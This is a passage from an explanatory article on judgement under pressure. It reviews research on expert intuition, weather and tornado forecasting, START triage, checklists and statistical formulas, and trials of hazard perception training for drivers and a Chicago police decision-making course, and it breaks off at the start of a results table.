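Recognition also creates expectations, and a broken expectation can be a warning. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water did not have the usual effect, and the house grew very hot but strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to the mismatch between what he noticed and what he had learned to expect. Experience of this kind both improves sensitivity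 and shortens response time. The officer noticed a danger that a novice might have missed and acted before he could explain it.

The interviews are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. The researchers did not study whether the decisions were correct, and they relied on the officers' memories of incidents, a few of which were more than five years old. When an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one, so the count of decision points depends partly on the interviewers' view of what was possible.

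One incident also indicates that firefighters rely less on recognition when a fire is unfamiliar. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had met. They used recognition to decide at 10 of its 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents.

### The case against intuition

Research on heuristics and biases, which Tversky and Kahneman founded, presents experts much less favourably. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which he wrote with Klein, reports that he felt certain he could predict how each candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain, an experience he named the illusion of validity.

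Researchers in Klein's tradition usually count people as experts if their colleagues rate them among the best, while those in Kahneman's compare experts' judgements with the best prediction a formula can make from the same information. An experienced clinician who does better than a novice but worse than the formula can meet the first standard and fail the second.

A fire commander's first thought comes from the memory of many fires. Someone without relevant memories will often have a first thought too, but it may be the answer to an easier question. For example, when people hear that a student called Julie could read fluently at the age of four and have to guess her university grades, most pick grades as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is a poor guide to university grades. Both kinds of intuition feel the same to the person having them, so confidence is a poor sign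 of whether an intuition is right.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

After several years of examining their disagreements, Kahneman and Klein reported in 2009 that they mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and from this they draw two conditions for it to be reliable. First, the signs people can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, people must have an adequate opportunity to learn these relationships, which means prolonged practice with quick, unmistakable feedback.

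Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet the conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs to teach new nurses.

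Either condition can fail without the other. Long-term political forecasting offers no reliable signs, so experience does not help. A burning skyscraper may well give signs that it will collapse when the heat shielding on its steel has been unexpectedly damaged, but firefighters have had no chance to learn them. Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, one doctor often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them.

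Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. A profession can meet these conditions for one task but not for another. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. The conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, however. Kahneman and Klein concede that it was not obvious how badly political experts would do until the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested their forecasts.

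### Weather forecasters and tornadoes

Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict rain. The atmosphere is fairly predictable a day or two ahead, and a forecaster soon learns whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that US forecasters could give reliable probabilities.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked 1.4 million forecasts that the US National Weather Service made between 2008 and 2010. In the cooler half of the year, the Service's next-day forecasts gave an average 20.1% chance of rain or snow, which fell 21.8% of the time. The NATO officials in Friedman's study, by contrast, were badly overconfident.

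A close average is a weak test, because anyone who forecast 21.8% every day would pass it. Bickel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with that strategy. The real forecasts had 47% less squared error one day ahead and 33% less three days ahead, so the forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones. Their calibration was not perfect. In the warmer months, only the next-day forecasts of 10% and 90% passed a strict statistical test, although with so many forecasts even a small error is enough to fail. Raising forecasts between 40% and 80% by five points would have brought them closer to the observed frequencies. Forecasters also work with computer models, so these figures don't measure human intuition alone.

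Weather forecasters find rarer events harder to predict. Kahneman and Klein cite research showing that they predict temperature and rain better than hail. Tornadoes are a time-critical case, because the local forecast office has only minutes to warn people. The National Weather Service aims to have a warning in force for at least 72% of a tornado's time on the ground, to give at least 13 minutes' notice, and to keep false alarms to at most 71% of warnings. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Service has missed the first two goals since 2011 but met the third in 9 of 12 years.

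The reason may be that forecasters began to require more evidence before issuing a warning. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they point to research suggesting that forecasters tried to reduce false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Forecasters who require more evidence issue fewer warnings, miss more tornadoes and give less notice. If this explanation is right, the forecasters did not become worse at recognising tornadoes.

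Forecasters have met the goal for notice of severe tornadoes, which account for about 44 of the roughly 1,400 tornadoes a year. This may be partly because of how the service calculates notice. It averages over every minute the tornado is on the ground, so when a warning precedes the tornado, each extra minute on the ground adds 30 seconds to the figure. Severe tornadoes tend to last longer. In one 2022 case, the warning came seven minutes after the tornado touched down, but the official figure was still 2.65 minutes' notice.

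More time might help forecasters as much as better judgement would. The US National Severe Storms Laboratory has built a system that can give up to two hours' notice of a tornado, according to the laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026). The National Weather Service has been trialling the system since 2025.

### Why experience fails in rare emergencies

Experience teaches people little about rare dangers. If a danger arises on one occasion in 1,000, after 1,000 occasions 37% of people have never met it (0.999^1000) and another 37% have met it once. One example is rarely enough to learn which signs matter. Experience can also mislead people. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) found that people were more likely to ignore a warning after a series of safe outcomes.

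Naval officers seldom face a real air attack, so they have little chance to learn what one looks like. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf only about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter, a false alarm that did the kind of harm people more often associate with a missed threat. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's combat system, among the most advanced in the Navy, recorded that it was climbing.

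### Rehearsal under stress

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Adaptive Team Coordination* (Entin and Serfaty, 1999) reports an experiment from the programme in which teams of naval officers learned to recognise rising stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. In simulated missions, these teams did better than they had before the training and better than teams without it. The experiment measured performance only in the simulator, and mistaken shootdowns are too rare for anyone to measure whether such training prevents them.

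Stress exposure training has three stages. Trainees learn what stress does to them, practise ways of coping, and then use these while the trainer gradually increases the stress. It grew out of stress inoculation training, a treatment for anxiety. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies of the older method, with 1,837 participants, and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. This is only indirect evidence about how people would perform in a fire or an air attack.

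Airlines have to prepare pilots for both startle, a reflex reaction to a sudden event, and surprise, a mismatch between what the pilot expects and what is happening. Conventional simulator sessions do this poorly because pilots often know which failure is coming. A team led by Annemarie Landman of Delft University of Technology had 20 pilots practise handling control problems in a simulated aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten practised the failures in an unpredictable and varied way, and the other ten did so predictably. Landman told Dolan (2018) that pilots with the varied training seemed to understand the situation better and performed better when surprised.

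Twenty pilots are a small sample, and the benefit may be limited to surprises related to the training. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training* notes that varied training has helped with such surprises, but that researchers still have to find out what helps with unrelated ones.

Some airlines therefore teach a single routine for every surprise. Pilots calm themselves with a breathing technique, then rebuild their picture of the situation. According to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, pilots made better decisions with such routines in simulator tests, and one version has been in operational use since 2017. But informal feedback suggests that pilots do not go through the full routine in real flights. The study asked pilots how useful they found the method and did not measure whether they handled emergencies better.

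In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015) tried to interrupt fire commanders' habit of moving straight from recognition to action. They taught commanders to check what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen and whether the benefit justified the risk. They tested the training in virtual reality, then in staged incidents, and finally in a building set on fire for the exercise. In all three settings, these commanders were more likely to form an explicit plan than commanders with standard training. The researchers measured planning and awareness, but not whether the training helped commanders save more people or property at real incidents.

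### Learning about probabilities

Another remedy is to teach people how likely rare dangers are. Suppose a factory has a gas leak on 1% of shifts, and its alarm sounds on 90% of shifts with a leak and 5% of those without. Most people find it hard to work out how likely a leak is when the alarm sounds. It is much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that keep the base rate in view. Of 1,000 shifts, 10 have a leak, and the alarm sounds on 9 of them. It also sounds on about 50 of the other 990. So 9 of about 59 alarms are real, or about 15%.

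McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined 35 articles on problems like this one. On average, about 4% of people solved them from percentages and about 24% from natural frequencies, so about three-quarters still failed even with natural frequencies. Training can help further. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, found that people who learned to translate percentages into counts retained the skill longer than those who learned to put the percentages into a formula.

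Natural frequencies are more useful before an alarm sounds than during it, because nobody works through such a sum while an alarm is sounding. A manager can use them to set the response to the alarm, or to explain to staff why most alarms are false and why they should still leave the building.

Simulation can also let people experience the odds. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) reported that people who had watched simulated investment returns felt better informed and took more risk. Later experiments with 3,804 people did not reproduce this. In one of them, shares had a 2% chance each quarter of losing about 70% of their value. People who had already invested for 20 quarters put 48% of their money into the shares, compared with 52% for people who had not. The small difference is understandable, since 67% of people who invest for 20 quarters never see a crash (0.98^20).

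Among people who had invested for 20 quarters, those who then read a written description of the likely returns put 40% into shares, against about 50% for those who used a simulation or a graph. People may therefore learn from words and numbers about rare events that a short spell of experience leaves out. A trainer can also make a rare event common in the simulator so that trainees learn to recognise it, but they may then overestimate how often it happens. Pilots who meet an engine failure in every session, for example, may suspect one too readily.

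### A decision tree for mass casualties

A rule fixed in advance moves the difficult thinking to a time when there is no deadline. One example is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, which a hospital and a fire department in California developed in the 1980s. It is a short decision tree that lets a rescuer sort each casualty of a large accident in less than a minute:

1. Can the person walk? If so, treatment can wait, and the category is "minor".
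2. Is the person breathing? If not, open the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe is "immediate", and someone who does not is "dead".
3. Is the person taking more than 30 breaths a minute? If so, "immediate".
4. Is there a pulse at the wrist? If not, "immediate".
5. Can the person follow a simple instruction? If not, "immediate". If so, "delayed".

Suppose that a woman cannot stand, takes 24 breaths a minute and has a pulse at the wrist, but does not squeeze the rescuer's hand when asked. She passes the questions on breathing and pulse, but her failure to respond to the request puts her in the "immediate" group. A man beside her with a broken leg who squeezes the rescuer's hand is "delayed", even if he is shouting.

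The tree has a low threshold because any single bad sign is enough to classify a patient as "immediate". In an invented example, each of three signs appears in 60% of critical patients and 10% of other patients, independently of the other two signs. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule for "immediate" | Critical patients found | False alarms among the others |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 60% | 10% |
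| Any one of the three signs | 94% | 27% |
| All three signs | 22% | 0.1% |

The designers thus set the threshold by deciding what each answer leads to. Using three signs also improves sensitivity, with *d*′ rising from 1.5 for one sign to 2.1 for any of the three.

*Does START Triage Work?* (Kahn, Schultz and colleagues, 2009) tested the tree against the outcomes of 148 casualties of a 2002 train crash in California. The rescuers had rated 66 of them correctly, 79 as too urgent and only 3 as not urgent enough. They had put 22 people in the "immediate" group, including the only 2 who belonged there judging by their outcomes. One would expect this pattern from a low threshold. Rating so many people as too urgent was manageable after this crash, but it could do harm where there are too few ambulances for everyone in the "immediate" group. The test also cannot show whether rescuers would have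 done better or worse without the tree.

### Checklists

A checklist helps when people know what to do but may forget a step. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

Studies of surgical checklists in real hospitals concern routine operations, not emergencies, and their results conflict. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% when 101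 hospitals did the same, a change that could be due to chance. Both studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, so other improvements may have affected the figures. One possible reason for the difference is that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

A checklist must also fit the time budget, unlike the one that the crew of flight 1549 had to use.

### Why formulas often match or beat experts

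Decision trees and checklists are mechanical methods, which combine the same information in the same way every time. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein cite a later review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was better in 63, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

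The main reason seems to be consistency. People often judge the same case differently on different days. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He calculated how much weight each clinician had given to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights by formula to new cases. The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on.

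Signal detection theory shows how much inconsistency can reduce accuracy. Suppose Ann's *d*′ of 2.12 comes from a formula that always weighs the signs as she does on average. If Ann's own judgements also vary at random from one occasion to the next, by as much as the natural spread between cases, her *d*′ falls to 2.12/√2, or 1.50. With a neutral threshold, her hit rate drops from 86% to 77% and her false alarm rate rises from 14% to 23%.

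Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to have a clear advantage when the signs are either weak or very reliable. People have trouble finding weak signs and using them consistently. When the signs are very reliable, a machine can be almost perfect, and people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. Between these extremes, the review gives little reason to replace an expert who has had good feedback. It included no cases in which clinicians overlooked a strong sign that a formula had found.

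To build a formula from data, the designer has to know which information matters, measure the outcome, collect many similar cases and expect the future to resemble them. Rare emergencies seldom provide enough cases for this, or for people to learn from experience. Designers can sometimes use physics instead. Engineers calculate V1 from the weight of the aircraft, the length of the runway and the performance of the brakes, so crews don't have to learn from overruns when it is too late to stop.

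## Can drivers be trained to notice danger sooner?

Most drivers have too few crashes to learn from them, so researchers have designed courses that show people many dangerous situations in a short time. These courses usually raise scores on hazard perception tests, and at least one has changed how people drive in their own cars. There is much less evidence that the courses prevent crashes.

### What does a hazard perception test measure?

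Most tests use video filmed from the driver's seat. In one kind, people click on another road user as soon as they predict a conflict, where the driver will have to brake or steer to avoid a collision. In another, the hazard prediction test, the clip cuts to black before the conflict develops, and people say what might happen next. *Further down the road* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2023) used six such clips. An assessor who did not know which participants had taken a course gave one point for each prediction that matched an expert panel's list.

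The instructions for this test avoid the word "hazard", because people have different thresholds for calling a situation hazardous and the researchers wanted to measure only sensitivity. The scoring only partly separates the two. Wrong predictions lose no marks, so a person who mentions every possibility can outscore someone equally perceptive who mentions only the likely ones.

Novices do worse on hazard perception tests than experienced drivers, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The review *Hazard Perception in Driving* reports that the skill seems to take decades of driving to acquire, so a course that teaches it faster would be valuable.

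Scores are also somewhat related to crash risk. In Queensland, Australia, new drivers who pass a hazard perception test can drive without restrictions, while those who fail spend another year under rules such as not driving in the dark. During that year, their crash risk is 25% higher than that of drivers who passed, despite the restrictions, according to *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. This does not prove that raising someone's score would make them safer, because careful people may both score better and crash less. To find out, researchers have to train some drivers and compare them with untrained ones.

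### What a trainee does in RAPT

Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT) is a short computer course that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed for new drivers. It teaches them where to look for dangers that are still out of sight. People are slow to judge how fast an object is approaching, so a driver who waits for the danger to appear may have little time to react. Looking in the right place beforehand also lets a driver slow down long before automatic emergency braking would activate.

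Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) tested a version with nine scenarios in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*. In one scenario, the trainee drives along a four-lane road towards a pedestrian crossing that is partly hidden by cars in the left lane. The trainee first takes a test. Photographs taken every few seconds from the driver's seat appear in order, and the trainee clicks wherever they would look if they were driving. The correct place to click is the area in front of the leading car, where a pedestrian could step out. The program gives no feedback at this stage.

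Training starts after the trainee has gone through all nine scenarios. A diagram introduces each situation, and the photographs appear again. A trainee who clicks on the right area is congratulated and sees a red oval around the spot. A trainee who misses it goes through the sequence again. After a second miss, the program shows the oval and an explanation of why the situation is dangerous. A final test repeats the nine scenarios without feedback. The whole program took trainees an average of 17.5 minutes, including about eight minutes of training.

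Trainees found an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards in the first test and 6.8 in the last. The share who clicked in the right place for the hidden crossing rose from 14% to 70%. However, both tests used the same photographs, so trainees may have remembered where to click. Clicking on pictures may also be a poor measure of the skill. Thomas and colleagues note that experienced drivers often do no better than novices on such tests, although eye tracking shows that they are better at looking for hazards when they drive.

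### How much do test scores improve?

RAPT is one of many courses. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 papers, 42 of them about drivers and the rest about motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. On average, trained drivers scored 0.78 standard deviations better than untrained drivers (*g* = 0.78). If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained driver does better than about 78% of untrained drivers.

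The effect of training varied considerably between studies. Training worked more consistently when people had to do something, such as make predictions, than when they only watched or listened. Single sessions also gave more consistent gains than courses of several sessions, but the courses and tests differed, so this does not show that further sessions are useless.

The US National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) reports that researchers in Washington State randomly assigned 1,512 teenage learners to hazard perception training or a control group. The trained group's average score rose from 40% to 63%. Scores also helped somewhat to predict who would drive dangerously. Each 10% improvement on questions about rear-end collisions was associated with a 20% lower likelihood that the researchers would class the learner as high-risk.

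### Do trained drivers behave differently on the road?

A higher score on a computer is useful only if people also look and act differently in traffic. Early studies of RAPT tracked novices' eyes as they drove on real roads. According to Thomas and colleagues, trained drivers looked at the critical places 64% of the time and untrained drivers 37%. These studies were small, and the drivers knew that a researcher in the car was watching them.

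An Australian trial came closer to everyday driving. It tested an online course developed by Mark Horswill and colleagues at the University of Queensland. The course has six half-hour sessions and uses more than 100 clips of real crashes. In one exercise, trainees watch a drive and describe what they are monitoring and what might happen. They then hear an expert's commentary on the same drive, which they can compare with their own. Between sessions, they choose a task to do on real drives, such as asking themselves what could cause a crash in the next five seconds.

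Researchers tested an online hazard perception course by putting GPS trackers and dashcams in young drivers' own cars. After four weeks, half of the drivers took the course, one session a week for six weeks, and the researchers then recorded everyone's driving for another eight weeks. According to the University of Queensland's *Online driving course delivers real life safety results* (2020), trained drivers in the initial sample sped less, and braked heavily and over-revved their engines less often. *Online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking speeding and over revving* describes the study as a randomised trial, so the two groups should have differed only by chance before the course.

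Heavy braking is a sensible thing to measure, because a driver who responds late has to brake harder. If a driver at speed *v* notices the danger at distance *D* and takes time *t* to start braking, the deceleration they need in order to stop in time is

*v*² / [2(*D* − *vt*)]

Suppose *v* is 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and *D* is 40 metres. A driver who starts braking after one second must slow by 3.7 metres per second every second. One who starts after two seconds must slow by 7.9, which is roughly an emergency stop. At 40 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds must slow by only 3.5. In this example, driving 10 km/h slower helps slightly more than responding a second sooner. The trained Australians also sped less, so their gentler braking does not prove that they noticed danger earlier, though it may still have made them safer.

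In the Washington trial, a phone app recorded 17 fewer distraction events per 100 miles among trained learners than in the control group. The app also measured speeding and hard braking, but the National Academies list no improvement in either among the key findings. Training therefore changed how people drove in both trials, but in different ways.

### Do they have fewer crashes?

The most direct test of RAPT took place in California. Thomas and colleagues recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six licensing offices, just after they had passed their driving test. Each office alternated weekly between RAPT and a comparison program that consisted only of RAPT's first test. SWOV calls this a randomised trial, but the researchers call it quasi-random, because the program drivers got depended on the week they passed. The two groups were very similar in age, sex and other characteristics, so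 this probably did little harm.

The researchers then checked official records of each driver's crashes over the following year.

| | Crashes, comparison group | Crashes, RAPT group | Estimated effect on crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 139 | 107 | 23.7% lower |
| Young women | 87 | 106 | 10.7% higher (not significant) |
| All | 226 | 213 | No significant effect |

A rough calculation from the totals suggests that the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 24% fall in crashes to a 10% rise, so the trial does not establish whether RAPT is useful for new drivers in general.

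The finding of a lower rate among young men is encouraging but tentative. The researchers' questions included a comparison between the sexes, so they did not simply search the data for a group that had benefited. But they had not predicted that only men would benefit. The evidence that training affected men and women differently was also borderline. In the model the researchers chose, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 4.7% of the time if training affected both sexes equally, just below the usual limit of 5%. In a more complicated model, the figure was 5.8%.

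SWOV suggests that young women had less to gain because they already crashed less. That could explain why training helped them less, but not why their crashes increased, if they really did. Thomas and colleagues suggest that men drive more and faster, or learn more from computer courses, but they could not test either idea.

It is also unclear how RAPT would have prevented crashes. Trainees who found more hazards in the tests did not crash less often than those who found fewer. The tests may have measured the skill badly, or the course may have encouraged drivers to look around more without making them better at recognising danger. In signal detection terms, the course would then have lowered their threshold for looking. This could still be worthwhile, since an unnecessary glance usually takes only a fraction of a second.

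#### Britain's test and a voluntary course

Britain requires learners to pass a hazard perception test before they get a licence. *Hazard Perception in Driving* reports an estimated 11.3% reduction in drivers' crash rate in the year after their test, excluding low-speed crashes and those off public roads. Learners were not randomly assigned to take the test, so other changes could have influenced the estimate. The estimate also combines all the test's possible effects, including keeping poor drivers off the road for longer and making learners practise.

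An effect of this size would be valuable but hard to detect in a trial. If crashes were as common as in California, researchers would need nearly 14,000 drivers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. The California study had fewer than 2,700 in each.

A British trial tested whether an additional course would help. Helman and Weekley (2024), in *Driver2020*, report that researchers randomly assigned learners aged 17 to 24 to several groups and offered one group three online modules in hazard perception. The researchers had predicted in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Driver2020*, that fewer drivers in this group would crash. Those drivers reported 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles in their first year, compared with 0.045 in the control group, and the statistical analysis found no effect on collisions.

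The main problem was that only 11% of the people offered the course completed even one module. If the modules had cut crashes by 23.7% among those who did, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only 2.6%. The control group also had to prepare for the compulsory test, so both groups had practised hazard perception. The trial is good evidence that offering a voluntary course achieves little, but weak evidence about how the course affects people who take it.

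Drivers who completed a module reported speeding slightly less often than similar drivers in the control group, and needed fewer attempts to pass the theory test, which includes the hazard perception test. But they had chosen to take the course, so they may have been more conscientious from the start.

#### Fifteen years of Dutch learners

A Dutch study, *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026), followed people for longer but did not assign them to training at random. It analysed 2,372 people who had learned on driving simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some had about four hours of hazard training, which included scenarios designed to make them crash. The program then showed them what they had missed and let them try again. Whether learners got this training depended on the equipment at their driving school. The comparison group also included people who had learned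 before the full training existed.

The trained learners needed an average of 39 hours of on-road lessons, compared with 43 for the others, and 64% passed their driving test at the first attempt, compared with 52%. The advantage did not last into their first year with a licence, when 10% of the trained drivers and 9% of the others reported an accident, and the groups reported similar numbers of errors and traffic violations.

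The training may still have prevented accidents. Only 124 trained drivers supplied accident data for the first year, so the study could have missed even a halving of their accident rate. Drivers also had to remember their accidents, sometimes years later. The lead author works for the company that makes the simulators, but this is unlikely to explain a result unfavourable to its product. The better test results may have come from the training, but schools with newer simulators may also have differed in other ways.

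#### What could the next trial settle?

A larger trial is under way in Washington State. According to its registration record (NCT06146634, reproduced by Syfrah, 2023), the researchers aim to include 8,000 learners at a driving school and randomise them by location. One group gets about an hour of hazard perception training, and another gets training in keeping attention on the road. A third watches videos about vehicle maintenance, and a fourth takes the school's usual course. The researchers will count crashes and near-crashes for up to a year after each learner gets a licence, and will also record hard braking and sharp cornering.

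The maintenance videos are an important improvement on the California study, where the comparison group went home after the first test. If drivers with hazard training crash less often than drivers who spent an hour learning to change engine oil, extra attention from researchers is unlikely to be the reason. The trial could also show whether the difference between men and women appears again.

The trial may still be too small to show whether training reduces crashes. If the four groups are equal in size and crashes are as common as in California, each group will have about 170 crashes. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of somewhat more than a quarter, but would probably miss one of 11%. It also assigns whole locations instead of individuals, which makes it less precise. Near-crashes and hard braking should be more frequent, so the trial should measure effects on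 them more clearly, but they are only indirect evidence about crashes. The trial's record, last updated in March 2026, contains no results and lists an expected completion date of February 2027.

### How long does the training last?

New drivers are at risk for months or years, so the skill needs to last longer than a few weeks. Horswill and colleagues randomly assigned young Australian drivers to take the six-session course or wait. About ten weeks after the course, the trained drivers still scored well above the others, and their scores had not declined significantly since a test in the second week. However, more than a quarter of the participants had dropped out before the first follow-up, leaving 108. The learners in the Washington trial reported by the National Academies also kept their improvement when tested after 65 days.

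The benefits of other courses have worn off sooner. In a 2013 experiment by Wetton and colleagues, reviewed by Horswill and colleagues, the benefit of a single type of video exercise was no longer significant after one week. The benefit of combining two types shrank but lasted the week. Reyes and O'Neal found in 2020 that two other courses had no overall effect in a simulator after six weeks.

The effects of training may last longer in video tests than in real driving. Chapman and colleagues found in 2002 that trained novices still scanned video clips more widely three to six months later, but the difference in their real driving was no longer significant. The best result comes from an early version of RAPT. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2011 that drivers trained with it were still more likely to look at the right places on real roads about eight months later. None of these studies lasted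 long enough to establish SWOV's claim that training permanently improves the way drivers observe the road.

To slow forgetting, the Australian course spaces its sessions at least a week apart and mixes several types of exercise. Research on learning has found that both practices help people remember. The trial tested the course as a whole, so it cannot show which of these features helped. Refresher sessions might extend the benefit, and they are cheap to provide online.

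### Does training make drivers overconfident?

Some earlier driver training has been followed by more crashes. A common explanation is that the training made drivers more confident, so they took more risks. Hazard perception training could have the same effect if people believed they could spot any danger in time.

The Australian course tries to prevent this. In one exercise, trainees click when they predict a conflict, then see how their response time compares with those of an average driver and an expert. In an earlier experiment, this kind of feedback lowered people's opinion of their own driving. Horswill and colleagues asked participants to compare their skill with a typical Brisbane driver's, and found no evidence that the course had made them more confident, either soon afterwards or ten weeks later. Thomas and colleagues did not measure confidence, so we cannot tell from their study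 whether it affected the young women's results.

Confidence does seem to grow with ordinary driving. In the Dutch study, drivers reported fewer errors in their most recent year than in their first, but more traffic violations. Those who thought themselves better than other drivers also reported more violations. Kuipers and colleagues consider hazard detection trainable, but think that keeping a safety margin depends more on emotion and motivation. A driver can learn to detect hazards sooner and then drive faster, which uses up the extra time to react. It is somewhat reassuring that trained drivers sped less in the Australian trial and that those who completed a module in the British trial reported speeding less.

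## Can police officers and emergency doctors be trained to judge better under pressure?

Short courses can change how police officers and emergency doctors decide at work, but the effects are modest and seem to fade within months. The evidence is stronger than for driver training, because police forces record uses of force and insurers record hospital transfers, and both are much more common than crashes. In the two most informative trials, Chicago police officers who took a course used force less often, and emergency doctors across the country who played a video game transferred more of their severely injured patients to trauma centres.

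### What Chicago's officers learned

Suppose an officer meets a large man shouting in a dark alley and sees something glint in his hand. If the officer mistakes a phone for a gun and fires, this false alarm could kill the man. In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2025) argue that such mistakes happen partly because officers under stress tend to settle on their first interpretation, and not only because of bad officers or lax rules. They designed a course, Situational Decision-making, that teaches officers to consider other interpretations, and tested it with the Chicago Police Department.

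An earlier working paper, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), also titled *A Cognitive View of Policing*, describes the course in detail. Officers attended four sessions of four hours, usually several weeks apart, in groups of about 16 with four trainers. They learned a five-step routine that starts with noticing their own stress or anger and then controlling it. Officers practised breathing exercises while listening to recordings of alarming radio calls, much as in stress exposure training. The other three steps are to think of more than one explanation for what is happening, to think of more than one response, and to consider what each response would lead to.

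The trainers also taught officers to recognise common errors, such as assuming the worst, taking someone's behaviour as a personal insult, or sticking to a first impression after the situation has changed. In one exercise, officers described a scene using only what a camera would record, such as a man raising his voice, and left out interpretations such as disrespect.

Officers also watched videos of ambiguous scenes and wrote down their explanations before discussing them. One video shows a young woman pacing barefoot outside an apartment on a snowy day. A man comes out, says she is his girlfriend's sister, and takes her back inside. In the real case behind the video, someone had kidnapped and assaulted her, and she felt unable to tell a male officer. The course therefore taught officers to look for hidden danger as well as innocent explanations.

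The last two sessions were all practical scenarios. Over the whole course, officers did about 12 exercises in a simulator, where they spoke to life-sized people on a screen while a trainer controlled the replies. They carried adapted guns, Tasers and pepper spray. About 60% of the scenarios were threatening, so that officers would not just learn to expect less danger. After each scenario, trainers asked them what they had thought was happening, what evidence they had, and what else it could have been. The course does not prescribe what to do in particular incidents, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)*.

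### What the tests showed four months later

The trial included 2,070 officers with at least two years' service. The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 of them to the course, choosing about half the officers in each unit and shift. The other 1,011 took other police courses. About four months after the training, 1,696 of the officers took a series of tests.

In one test, police officers watched a nine-second video in which police stop a car and the driver jumps out and runs to the rear door. Small details show that a hospital is nearby. Trained and untrained officers offered about the same number of explanations, but 64% of trained officers suggested that the driver might need help, compared with 58% of untrained officers.

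Another test used photographs of ambiguous scenes, such as a person reaching through a car window who could be a thief or a locked-out owner. Trained officers remembered more of the details that supported the explanation they had rejected. They also chose between the two explanations slightly faster, although the researchers had expected them to be slower. This may be because they had already considered both while looking at the photograph.

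These differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for the remembered details. Officers may also have given answers they thought the researchers wanted, although remembering a detail is harder to fake. The untrained officers judged 49% of the white people in the photographs to be committing a crime but only 36% of the Black people, although the photographs were otherwise identical. Dube and colleagues attribute this gap to officers' wish to give acceptable answers.

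In the simulator, trained officers were about 6 percentage points more likely than untrained ones to shoot at someone who posed a direct threat, and no more likely to shoot at anyone else. This means they had better sensitivity, the ability to tell direct threats from other people. But the trained officers had already practised in the simulator during the course. The researchers also counted a man holding a gun to his wife's head as posing no direct threat, so holding fire may not always have been the better decision.

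### Did officers behave differently on the street?

The researchers then compared police records for the first four months after the training.

| Per month | Untrained officers | Trained officers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
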